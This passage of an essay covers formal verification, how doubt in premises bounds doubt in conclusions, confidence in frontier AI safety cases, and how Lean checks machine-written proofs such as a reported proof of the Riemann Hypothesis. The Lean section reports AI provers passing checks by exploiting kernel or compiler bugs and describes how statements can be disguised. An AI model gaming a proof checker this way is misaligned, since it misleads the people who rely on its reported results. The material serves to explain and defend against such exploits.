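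Decades later, in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Peter Ladkin (2019) offered a short refutation of the blanket claim that verification is impossible. A specification can be a statement that is true whatever happens, such as "The output is 5 or it is not 5." Every running program meets this specification on every machine, and the proof takes one step, so the blanket claim is false. But we learn nothing about the program from the proof, because broken machines meet the specification too. Proving that a program meets a specification that rules something out requires premises about the machine.

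Machine checking cannot answer Fetzer completely, since the checker is itself a program on a physical machine. It has made his point less important in practice, as one can see from McCarthy's list of the ways in which a verified program may still fail:

- the machine may break down
- the manual may misdescribe the machine
- the compiler may contain an error
- the program that checks the proof may be faulty
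- the specification may not describe what the customer wanted

Engineers can work on the first four once and use the results for many programs. They can rerun a proof on another machine, verify the compiler and have the checker examine proofs about itself. McCarthy admitted that this self-check is not conclusive, but thought it unlikely that a bug in a checker would happen to make it approve itself. People have still found bugs in the parts of verified software that the proofs did not cover. The fifth item is different because somebody has to get it right again for every new task.

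Smith's argument has lasted better than Fetzer's for this reason, and Leveson, who had signed the letter against Fetzer, later made it herself. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models" and that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. Andrew Dickson has since made a related argument about AI systems that act in the physical world.

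### The cost of never being wrong

Even with perfect premises, a system that may answer only when it is certain to be right will sometimes have to say "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved a version of this. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is **accurate** if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain. If it chooses its answers partly at random, every answer that it has any chance of giving must be right.
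- A group of people **trusts** a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at **human level** if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. The proof adapts methods that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing used in the 1930s. Take any AI system A that reads programs and answers "always halts", "does not always halt" or "don't know", where a program halts if it eventually stops. Now construct a program G that works as follows:

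1. G receives a program P and a record R, which is supposed to show A's computation when it examined P.
2. If R is a genuine record and ends with the answer "always halts", G runs P on the pair (P, R) and then returns a different output from P's.
3. In every other case, G stops at once.

If A is accurate, G always halts, because G only runs programs that always halt. But A cannot answer that G always halts. Suppose it did, and let R be the record of that answer. Given the pair (G, R), G would run itself on (G, R) and return a different output from the one it returns, which is impossible. A also cannot answer "does not always halt", because that would be false, so it has to abstain. People who trust A can follow this reasoning to conclude that G always halts, and so solve a problem that A cannot.

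But their solution depends on the premise that A is accurate. If A is wrong about some program, G may run that program forever, and the people who trusted A will be wrong about G. They do better than A here because they take its accuracy for granted, not because they reason better. If A used the same premise to answer "always halts", it would run into the contradiction.

Panigrahy and Sharan also construct, for any number of steps n, a program with a short proof that it does not halt within n steps, although A needs almost n steps to find this out. They then relax the accuracy requirement. If A always halts and gives probabilities that only have to be within 0.25 of the true ones, some program provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, but A always abstains on it. Developers can train a new version of A to handle G, but the same construction then yields another program that defeats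 the new version.

None of this shows how often a practical system would have to abstain. By these definitions, a system that fails to solve a single program lacks human-level reasoning, even if it solves everything anyone will ever ask it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also suggest, more speculatively, that programs that call the AI system examining them may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general. An airline's customers are unlikely to ask its chatbot about such a program. The chatbot would abstain for ordinary reasons, such as a solver running out of time or a fare rule that does not cover the case.

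The definition of accuracy sets no minimum number of answers, so a developer who reports that a system has never been wrong should also report how often it answers.

### When moving the problem is progress

Proof does move the problem to the premises, but this is progress if the premises are easier to inspect than the output was. Accountants, for example, replace the question "Is this total right?" with "Are these receipts genuine?" because they can examine receipts. If the premises are harder to inspect, the proof makes matters worse, because it adds work and may also make people overconfident.

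The compression library's proof is clear progress because someone who doubts Claude's code can read a one-line theorem and the definitions it uses instead of studying all of the code. She is more likely to notice what the theorem leaves out than to find a bug in the code.

Proving a factoring program correct gains very little, because anyone who doubts that 2 and 7 are factors of 14 can multiply them. Writing a correct specification for the whole program is harder than checking a single answer, as Smith's programmer discovered.

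The railway payroll lies somewhere in between. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that the specification of a real system is often about as long as the system itself, and that it may change daily. Even so, a payroll clerk who cannot read code can compare a list of 3,000 rates with the agreements that set them, and she only has to do it once for all the employees. Likewise, an airline's fare rules can be checked once for all customers. But if the clerk overlooks a wrong rate, every payslip that uses it will be wrong despite having a valid proof.

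For synthetic DNA, the premises seem harder to inspect than the output. A biologist judging one suspicious sequence can compare it with known pathogens and ask colleagues. To judge the world model, she would have to decide whether a mathematical account of how molecules cause disease is accurate for every sequence a customer might order. A conservative model would help, since it could reject any sequence biologists do not understand, but it would also reject many harmless orders.

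Supporters of proof expect that people can usually find premises simpler than the outputs they are worried about, and they tend to choose examples such as compression and computer passwords. Hatfield-Dodds expects the opposite for the dangers that matter most, citing biology. Those who want to keep the proof and measure the doubt in its premises think neither side can settle the question in general, because the answer depends on how likely each premise is to be false.

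## The case for keeping the proof and measuring the doubt in its premises

To measure the doubt in a proof, one needs a way to get from the doubt in its premises to the doubt in its conclusion. Probability theory has a simple rule for this, and the philosopher Ernest Adams built a logic of uncertain premises on it. The uncertainty of a statement, written U, is the probability that it is false, so a statement that is 99% probable has an uncertainty of 1%. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

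U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n)

The proof takes two steps:

1. If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise is false. So the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the probability that at least one premise is false.
2. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, because the sum counts twice any case in which two of them happen.

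The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the result to Patrick Suppes, who published it in 1966. In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine (1975) also cite a 1965 paper by Adams and add that probability theorists apparently knew the result well.

Suppose an Air Canada employee had been 95% sure of the fare rule and 99% sure of the dates of Moffatt's flights. The uncertainties of 5% and 1% add up to 6%, so the conclusion about the refund would have been at least 94% probable.

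The table below gives the bound for longer proofs. The last column applies if the premises fail independently and any false premise makes the conclusion false.

| Premises in the proof | Probability of each | Highest possible uncertainty of the conclusion | Uncertainty if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 4% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 99% | 20% | 18% |
| 40 | 99% | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 100% | 63% |
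| 10 | 99.99% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With a hundred premises that are each 99% probable, the upper bound on the conclusion's uncertainty is 100%, which guarantees nothing. An airline that wants its conclusions to be 99.9% probable and uses ten premises in each proof needs premises that are 99.99% probable.

The uncertainty that premises add to an answer depends on how many of them its proof uses, not on how many the system has stored. If an airline has 40 fare rules, each 99% likely to be correct, there may be a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. But if the proof of one customer's answer uses only four rules, they add at most 4% to its uncertainty. If an employee checks those four and raises each to 99.9%, that maximum falls to 0.4%.

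The proof is worth keeping even when its premises are doubtful, mainly because, unlike a language model's unaided answer, it identifies the four rules the employee needs to check.

### Many small doubts

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox shows how small doubts can add up to certain error. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and exactly one winner, the statement "Ticket 1 will lose" is 99.9% probable, and so is the same statement about every other ticket. Together, these thousand premises imply that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false. The argument is valid, but the premises' uncertainties of 0.1% each add up to 100%.

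In David Makinson's preface paradox, an author has good reason to believe every statement in her book, but writes in the preface that the book must contain mistakes. If the book makes 300 statements that are each 99% probable, the bound on their joint uncertainty is again 100%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 95%. So the author is right to believe each statement and to doubt that they are all true. But the preface contradicts the 300 statements taken together, so a program that took all 301 as premises could derive any statement.

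Both paradoxes are reasons not to accept every statement above some level of probability and then reason as if it were certain. Doing so causes little harm in an argument with three or four premises, but in one with a thousand it can lead from nearly certain premises to a conclusion that is certainly false.

### Premises that a conclusion can do without

The simple sum is often too high because a proof may have premises to spare. Suppose an airline gives its bereavement fare to anyone who asks before flying and has either a death certificate or a letter from a funeral director. A clerk has four premises about one passenger, with uncertainties from an abstract example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

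- She asked before flying (1/11).
- She has a genuine death certificate (2/11).
- She has a genuine letter from a funeral director (2/11).
- She belongs to the frequent-flyer programme (4/11).

The sum is 9/11. Membership of the programme doesn't affect this fare, so the clerk can leave it out, and the bound falls to 5/11.

Adams and Levine lower this bound further by giving each premise a weight. A group of premises is essential if removing the whole group stops the conclusion from following but removing only part of it does not. A premise's weight is 1 divided by the size of the smallest essential group it belongs to, or zero if it belongs to none. Asking before flying is essential by itself, so its weight is 1. The two documents form an essential group of two, so each has a weight of 1/2, and membership has a weight of 0. Multiplying each premise's uncertainty by its weight gives 1/11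 for each of the first three premises and zero for membership. The uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of these, 3/11.

The clerk would get the same 3/11 from the death certificate alone. In the worst case the letter adds nothing, because any passenger who forged one document also forged the other.

Spare premises help more when the conclusion needs most of them but not all. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey in which 629 out of 1,000 people say that they are Democrats. The answers together imply that exactly 629 are Democrats, but a few people will have answered wrongly, so that conclusion is rash. It is much safer to conclude that at least 600 are Democrats, which remains true even if 29 of the 629 are not.

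They work out the bound for a simpler case, in which each of the 1,000 premises has the form "this person is a Democrat" and an uncertainty of 2%. The bound is 100% for the conclusion that all 1,000 are Democrats, but 20% for the conclusion that more than 900 are. On average 20 of the premises are false, but the weaker conclusion is false only if at least 100 are. If that happened more than a fifth of the time, the average would be higher than 20.

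### How likely the worst case is

A conclusion's uncertainty equals the sum of its premises' uncertainties only if no two premises are ever false together and any false premise makes the conclusion false. Suppose a conclusion has twenty premises, each with an uncertainty of 1%, and is false if any of them is false. Its uncertainty is 20% if the errors never coincide, about 18% if they are independent, and 1% if all twenty premises are always true or false together. The uncertainty is lower if the conclusion can be true despite a false premise. For example, the chatbot's false rule gave the right answer about every eligible passenger who asked before flying.

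Lowering the bound requires information about how the errors are related, which the argument's form alone does not provide. As long as the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs each of them, some assignment of probabilities reaches the bound.

Whether errors in the premises are independent often makes a large difference to the conclusion's uncertainty. Suppose three premises each have an uncertainty of 10%, and the conclusion is that at least two of them are true. With independent errors, Adams and Levine calculate an uncertainty of 2.8% for the conclusion. The worst case is 15%, when errors always come in pairs. Each of the three possible pairs is false 5% of the time, so each premise is false 10% of the time and the conclusion 15% of the time.

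Some arguments have been called "deceptively deductive" because they are valid but owe most of their strength to an unstated assumption of independence. Suppose a program compares every pair among ten photographs, 45 pairs in all, and reports a match each time. If the reports are correct, it follows that all ten show the same person. If each report has an uncertainty of 10%, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as 50%. But if the reports err independently, and every way of sorting the photographs by person was equally likely beforehand, the conclusion's uncertainty is about 2% even when each report is right just two-thirds of the time. The assumption of independence comes from experience with such programs, so someone who trusts the conclusion relies on induction as well as deduction.

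An inductive argument can also support its conclusion better than a valid argument does. A valid argument from two premises that are each 70% probable guarantees only that its conclusion is at least 40% probable. If 980 of the last 1,000 similar refund requests succeeded, the next one has about a 98% chance of succeeding, although its success does not follow from the record. Adams and Levine make the same point with a falling barometer. It gives someone who knows what it means good reason to expect a change in the weather, but the change does not follow from the reading.

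Adding a premise such as "this request is not one of the exceptions" makes the argument about refunds valid. The premise is about 98% probable, so the conclusion is no more certain than before, but the doubt is now in a statement that people can examine. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, want engineers to add such premises throughout a safety argument. They think if the reasons for a claim only strongly suggest it, the step is either a fallacy or lacks a premise, and the gap may hide a danger.

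### Adding up the doubts in a safety case

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear power stations write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013), Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, separates "epistemic doubt", which is about what engineers know of a system and its surroundings, from "logic doubt", which is about how they reason from that knowledge. Formal verification can eliminate logic doubt, subject to some caveats. Reducing epistemic doubt requires human experience and insight, and Rushby considers this the main challenge.

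Even a rough figure for this doubt can be useful. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an airliner must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, its chance of surviving another n hours is about 50%, so they would have to test it for about 115,000 years. But if the design and verification have already made them 95% confident that it has no critical faults, n hours without a failure are enough to expect roughly ten times as many more. That confidence is far too low to justify flying by itself, but it can be enough when combined with test results and the record of the first aircraft in service.

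Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and Rushby presented a method for writing and judging such arguments in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They treat a safety case as a proof in ordinary language that leads from evidence and assumptions to a claim such as "the system is safe". Engineers first try to answer every credible objection, then attach probabilities only to arguments they have judged sound, because a single number can hide a broken argument. For example, the average confidence in twenty claims stays high even if one of them is almost certainly false.

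Until recently, Bloomfield and Rushby's cautious way of combining the probabilities was the "sum of doubts", in which the doubt about a claim is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims that support it. This applies the bound of Suppes and Adams at each step of the argument.

Steve Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied it to part of a safety case for an advanced AI system. The part concerns a promise that if the system makes a new type of cyberattack possible, its developer will detect this and take the system offline within seven days. Three claims support the promise:

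- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer revises the safety case within five days of the detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of finding that the case no longer holds.

Each of the three claims rests on evidence and a side condition, and the step from the claims to the promise has its own side condition, making seven items in all. With probabilities chosen for illustration, confidence in the three claims was 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts add up to 115%, so the method guarantees no minimum confidence in the promise. For 95% confidence in the promise, each of the seven items would have to be about 99.3% probable. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, and a complete safety case would have many more items.

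They also multiplied the probabilities, as one may if the errors are independent, and again needed about 99.3% for each item. (They write that the sum of doubts is exact when the doubts are independent. In fact it is exact when no two of the doubts can be true together.)

Both calculations treat the promise as broken whenever one of the three claims is false. But if the developer took two days to detect an attack and three to revise the safety case, it could still meet the seven-day limit. Barrett and colleagues mention this. A premise about the total time would need less evidence than three premises about its parts.

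Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented the method, no longer recommend the sum of doubts for general use, because it always gives very low confidence at the top of a large argument (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, December 2025). They now choose a formula based on how the supporting claims are related. The table shows the results for three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

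| How the three claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nobody knows how their errors are related | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All are necessary, and their errors are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before, and the second and third are 89% and 95% probable if the earlier ones are true | Multiply 90%, 89% and 95% | 76% |
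| Each covers a separate and equally important part of the problem | Take the average | 85% |
| They all remove the same doubts | Take the highest | 90% |
| They are independent reasons for the same conclusion | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of formula matters more here than small errors in the three numbers. The new method gives about 22% for the AI safety case, because each of the three claims builds on the one before. That is better than nothing, but no developer could rely on it.

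Averaging confidence across premises can overstate confidence in a conclusion that needs all of them to be true. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an engineer is 90% confident that a system handles one hazard, 95% confident about a second hazard and 80% confident about everything else. Weighting these figures by each part's share of the risk gives 90.5%, which is a fair estimate of the chance that the system will handle the next hazard that comes up. But the doubts add up to 35%, so confidence that the system handles every hazard may be as low as 65%.

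### Where the probabilities come from

Many of these probabilities are guesses, and critics object that figures such as 90.5% make them look precise. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this can be dangerous. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that made the risk look too small. Words can mislead too. During the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure.

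A guess can still settle some decisions. If a clerk can only say that each of four rules is between 95% and 99% probable, the upper bound on the probability that the conclusion is false lies somewhere between 4% and 20%. That may be good enough for a refund of a few hundred dollars, but not for a drug dose. Working backwards from the required certainty needs no guesses. Barrett and colleagues calculated that the monitoring had to be about 99.3% reliable without having to know how reliable it was.

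When many premises are of the same kind, people can measure how often they are wrong instead of guessing. Suppose an AI model translates thousands of rules into a formal language, a task whose error rates researchers have begun to measure. If experts check 300 randomly chosen translations and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. This takes fairly little work and supports the 99% in the first rows of the earlier table. To support the 99.99% in its last row with the same confidence, they would have to check about 30,000 translations and find no mistakes.

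The evidence also has to be of a kind that would look different if the premise were false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure from the statistician I. J. Good:

log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)]

An employee who tests the chatbot's rule only on passengers who have not yet flown will get correct answers whether or not the rule is right. The probability of a correct answer is the same in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and its logarithm is 0. These tests therefore provide no evidence about the rule, however many the employee runs.

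When no good figures exist, Steve Barrett and colleagues suggest having several language models act as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This procedure is easier to repeat than one with human experts, but repeating it will also reproduce any mistake the models share. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method without probabilities, in which engineers list the reasons to doubt a claim and report how many they have resolved, such as eight out of ten. The count is easy to verify, but it doesn't measure how serious the other two doubts are, and a team that thinks of few doubts gets a good score with little work.

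### Errors with a common cause

When one person has written all of an airline's fare rules and one language model has translated them all, the errors have a common cause, so calculations that assume independence may be wrong. The sum bound does not need that assumption. If a conclusion needs every premise, a common cause that makes errors coincide helps, because it lowers the chance that at least one premise is false.

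Common causes do harm when people rely on several reasons for the same claim. If two independent methods each have a 49% chance of settling a question, there is a 74% chance that at least one will. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that without independence, the chance could be anything from 49%, if the methods succeed in exactly the same cases, to 98%, if they never both succeed. They suggest trying different assumptions and investigating further if the result changes much.

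Errors with a common cause can also affect many customers at once. A 1% uncertainty about a fare rule means there is a 1% chance that the rule is wrong, perhaps for thousands of people, not that one customer in a hundred will get a wrong answer. An airline that could pay for a few mistakes each week may not be able to pay for thousands together.

### Premises that nobody wrote down

The sum of the doubts covers only the listed premises, so the engineers at Thule could have quantified their doubt about every assumption in their model and still left out the moon.

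Assurance 2.0 deals with this by adding a premise about the list. When engineers argue that a system is safe because it handles each hazard, they must also claim that they have identified all the hazards, and support that claim with evidence such as a careful search by an established method. An airline could likewise add the premise "no exception outside these 40 rules applies to this request". It could estimate that premise's probability by counting how often staff had to overrule the written rules in past cases.

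An estimate from past cases is reliable only to the extent that future cases resemble them. Steve Barrett and colleagues met this problem with new types of cyberattack. Nobody can test an AI system for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the safety case relies on monitoring after release. But the monitoring may also miss an unfamiliar attack, and experts would have to assess the attack in advance to judge how serious that would be. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that a system can withstand events its designers did not foresee. When such attacks are possible, the calculation should include a large term for the unknown, and the rest of the proof can do little to reduce the total doubt.

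### What a search does to the premises

The 4% for a proof with four rules assumes that these rules are no more doubtful than the other 36. This assumption is reasonable if the customer's question determines which rules apply, but it can be badly wrong if a program has searched for any combination of rules that gives a desired result.

Suppose the correct rules never allow a payment of $10,000 for a late suitcase, and a passenger's AI agent looks for a proof that she is owed that amount. If all 40 rules in the formal rulebook are right, no such proof exists. The agent tries combinations of rules until it finds a proof that uses four of them. The uncertainties of those four rules add up to 4%, but the conclusion is certainly false, because the agent could only succeed by finding a mistake in the rulebook. Similarly, a search for a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about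 whole numbers, found an error instead of a genuine disproof.

Ordinary requests can have a weaker form of the same effect. Suppose 1,000 passengers ask for a refund and 20 qualify. One of the 40 rules is wrong, and it lets the prover construct proofs for 20 of the other 980 passengers. Half of the accepted proofs then have a false conclusion, although 97.5% of the rules are correct. The share of false conclusions will rise if passengers tell each other which questions lead to a refund.

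The sum bound still holds in these examples, but the uncertainties in it must account for the search. A rule that was 99% probable when the employees wrote it may be much less probable once an agent has used it to prove something surprising. Another bound holds however the program chooses its proofs. If all the premises available to the program are true, it cannot prove anything false. So the probability that a search ends in a false conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of all the premises it could have used, which for the rulebook is 40% instead of 4%. This is a good reason to give a prover no more premises than it needs.

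The airline can also run the same kind of search itself. Before it lets the system answer customers, it can have a prover look for proofs of results known to be wrong, such as a refund larger than the ticket price. Any proof it finds contains at least one false premise, which employees can look for among the few rules the proof uses. If the prover finds nothing, the mistakes easiest to exploit are probably gone. A more capable prover might still find others, so the airline should test with one at least as capable as any its customers can use.

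## How far machine-checked proofs in mathematics can be trusted

Proofs can be trusted most in mathematics, because nearly all mathematicians start from the same few axioms, which are premises they accept without proof. In other fields, an airline has to look up its fare rules, and an engineer has to defend her world model. Mathematicians have used the standard axioms of set theory for about a century, and nobody has derived a contradiction from them. The remaining doubt about a machine-checked theorem is mostly about whether its formal statement means what people take it to mean, and whether the proof checker works.

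For a long time, only specialists had to worry about how far machine-checked proofs can be trusted. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs of famous conjectures. The proofs were too long for anyone to read, so mathematicians had to decide whether a machine check was enough.

### How Lean's kernel checks a proof

Most programming languages use types to distinguish numbers from text, so that trying to divide a name by 3 produces an error message. Lean also treats every statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. As in de Moura's example, a proof that 3 is odd has two parts: a whole number k, and a proof that 3 = 2k + 1. Given k = 1, the kernel computes 2 × 1 + 1, gets 3 and accepts the proof.

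A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. When the function is applied to an input, the kernel checks that the input has type P. If the input proves some other statement, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the whole proof. A small set of rules like this one is enough for every theorem, however long its proof is.

For a serious theorem, people and AI models write Lean code rather than writing out these objects by hand. The code is full of shortcuts, such as a command that finishes a routine calculation, and the elaborator, a program much larger than the kernel, turns it into an object that the kernel can check. The elaborator has bugs, but they do little harm as long as the kernel checks its output. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts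 add up without knowing the business.

Most Lean proofs also use three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a mathematician pick an object from any non-empty collection without saying which one. The third lets her treat equivalent objects as equal, as people do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. Logicians have shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory remains consistent when they add infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinite set. Few set theorists expect a contradiction in that larger theory, but Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so the consistency of Lean's logic has to remain a premise.

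### What the check relies on

The Lean manual recommends different checks depending on whether a proof's author is honest but may have made mistakes, or is malicious and may have exploited bugs or disguised the statement being proved. It puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. This makes sense even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards exploiting loopholes. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion that Rute (2025) opened on the Lean community's forum, Niels Voss recalls that some published proofs by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover V2 were invalid. They relied on a bug in an old version of Lean that sometimes treated a failed step as complete without a warning.

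The manual describes four checks, each stricter than the one before:

| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Blue double tick in the editor | Gaps in the proof of this theorem, and honest bugs in the shortcuts |
| List of the axioms used | Gaps in earlier results that the theorem relies on, and extra axioms |
| Replay of the stored proof through the kernel | Code that added a theorem without sending it through the kernel |
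| Comparator | Code that changes the meaning of the statement or tampers with the computer |

Comparator needs a "challenge file", in which someone trustworthy has stated the theorem without a proof. It builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and exports the result as plain data. Then it runs the data through the kernel and compares the proved theorem with the one in the challenge file.

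According to the manual, people still have to trust five things after all four checks: that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, that Comparator's code works, that the sandbox is secure, and that the challenge file states the intended theorem. The computer also has to work, though people can address that by using several computers.

The trusted base grows if part of a proof bypasses the kernel. Lean can run a long calculation as compiled code instead of checking it in the kernel, which is faster but requires trusting the compiler. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reports a function for cutting up text that gave one result by its definition and another when compiled. From that contradiction the company derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the editor showed the blue ticks. The proof failed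 the second check because the list of axioms had a fourth entry for the compiled calculation.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

for complex numbers s with a real part above 1, and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would say a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread out.

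On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge says a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. The code also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

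A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library. The statement works through four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published eight days before the release, so nobody could have chosen them to suit this proof.

The first criterion is that the formal statement is correct. Without it, the rest could all go well and prove nothing of interest. Suppose the definition had covered only zeros with a real part above 1. There are none, so "all of them have real part 1/2" would be true, easy to prove and worthless. In words, the definition in Mathlib is:

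If ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The second condition excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third is needed because zeta has no value at 1, but a Lean function must return a value for every input. Loeffler and Stoll reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof appeared. De Millo and colleagues objected to verification partly because programmers adjust a specification and a program until they match. Here the statement was fixed before Claude began, by people who had no proof to fit it to.

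The sentence is short, but it rests on Mathlib's definitions of complex numbers, zeta and much else. One way to test such definitions is to see whether the right consequences follow. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also checked whether the new proof yields other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. There are many of these. One, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, needs only school arithmetic and logarithms. Write σ(n) for the sum of the divisors of n, and H(n) for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly if

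σ(n) ≤ H(n) + e^H(n) × ln H(n)

for every whole number n from 1 upwards. For n = 12 the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.3.

The second criterion is that the code compiles, which rules out the possibility that files are missing or that the proof works only on Alpöge's computer. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported file. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the build with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical.

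The third criterion is that the code must prove that statement, not one that merely looks like it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can override Lean's standard definitions of the whole numbers and then prove a different statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Because nobody could rule this out by reading 17 million lines, volunteers put the statement into a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem has the same statement.

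The last criterion, that the proof is valid, covers both kernel bugs and tampering. Building Lean code can run any program its author has hidden in it, so the volunteers checked an export, which is data that cannot run. Sutherland's copy is 61.6 gigabytes. Nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it in just under 28 minutes. Con-leche, a newer checker, took three and a quarter minutes. Another checker, lean4lean, went through the compiled files one at a time and accepted 175,182 of them. It reached its step limit on the other five and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

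The versions of con-leche and con-ron, a related checker, that came with Lean did not support one construction in the proof, so their result was "unknown" rather than a rejection. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities list Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had checked the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's own run of that check was still running on 22 November. By then he had separately replayed every module through the official kernel.

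Con-leche and con-ron come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. This matters to anyone who doubts Lean's logic as well as its code. A valid Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would show that the hypothesis is true as long as Lean's logic is consistent. If the hypothesis were false, some number n would violate Lagarias's inequality, and a finite calculation would show it. Lean's logic can carry out that calculation, and it can also derive the inequality for all n from the Riemann Hypothesis. Given a valid proof of the hypothesis, it would therefore prove both that n satisfies the inequality and that it doesn't, so it would be inconsistent.

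### The independent check and the shorter proof

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check using the files Alpöge had published. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that every module compiled, Lean's kernel accepted each one on replay, and nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results depend on. The axioms were the three standard ones. He also searched the source files for unproved assumptions and explained why the formal theorems correctly express the intended results.

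Sutherland published the export and Rubinstein his scripts, so anyone with a large enough computer can run the fastest check in under four minutes. It therefore matters little here that both ran their checks with Claude Code, the programming agent made by Anthropic, whose proof they were examining, or that Anthropic had money at stake. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the company was about to enter the stock market.

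On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable edition has 300,000. A day later, Rubinstein reported that Comparator had confirmed the statements and that six kernels had accepted the compact edition: Lean's default kernel, a stricter version of it, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. He could not use the sandbox on his computers, but Sutherland got the same result with it.

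The shorter proof is a rewriting of the first, so it is not independent evidence about the mathematics, though it is some evidence that the first proof did not depend on a kernel bug. If the first proof had depended on one somewhere in its 17 million lines, the shorter proof would have had to contain the same step, or another like it, even though more than 99% of the text was removed.

In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and, according to Xataka, declared themselves 99% certain. Hales then spent more than a decade on a machine-checked version. By comparison, Sutherland has put the chance that something is wrong with the Riemann proof at "approximately zero". He gave no calculation, though some people wanted one because of the record of Lean's kernel the previous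 summer.

### A disproof that Lean should have rejected

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure applied repeatedly to a positive whole number, which halves the number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 6, the procedure gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number leads to 1, and nobody has proved or disproved it.

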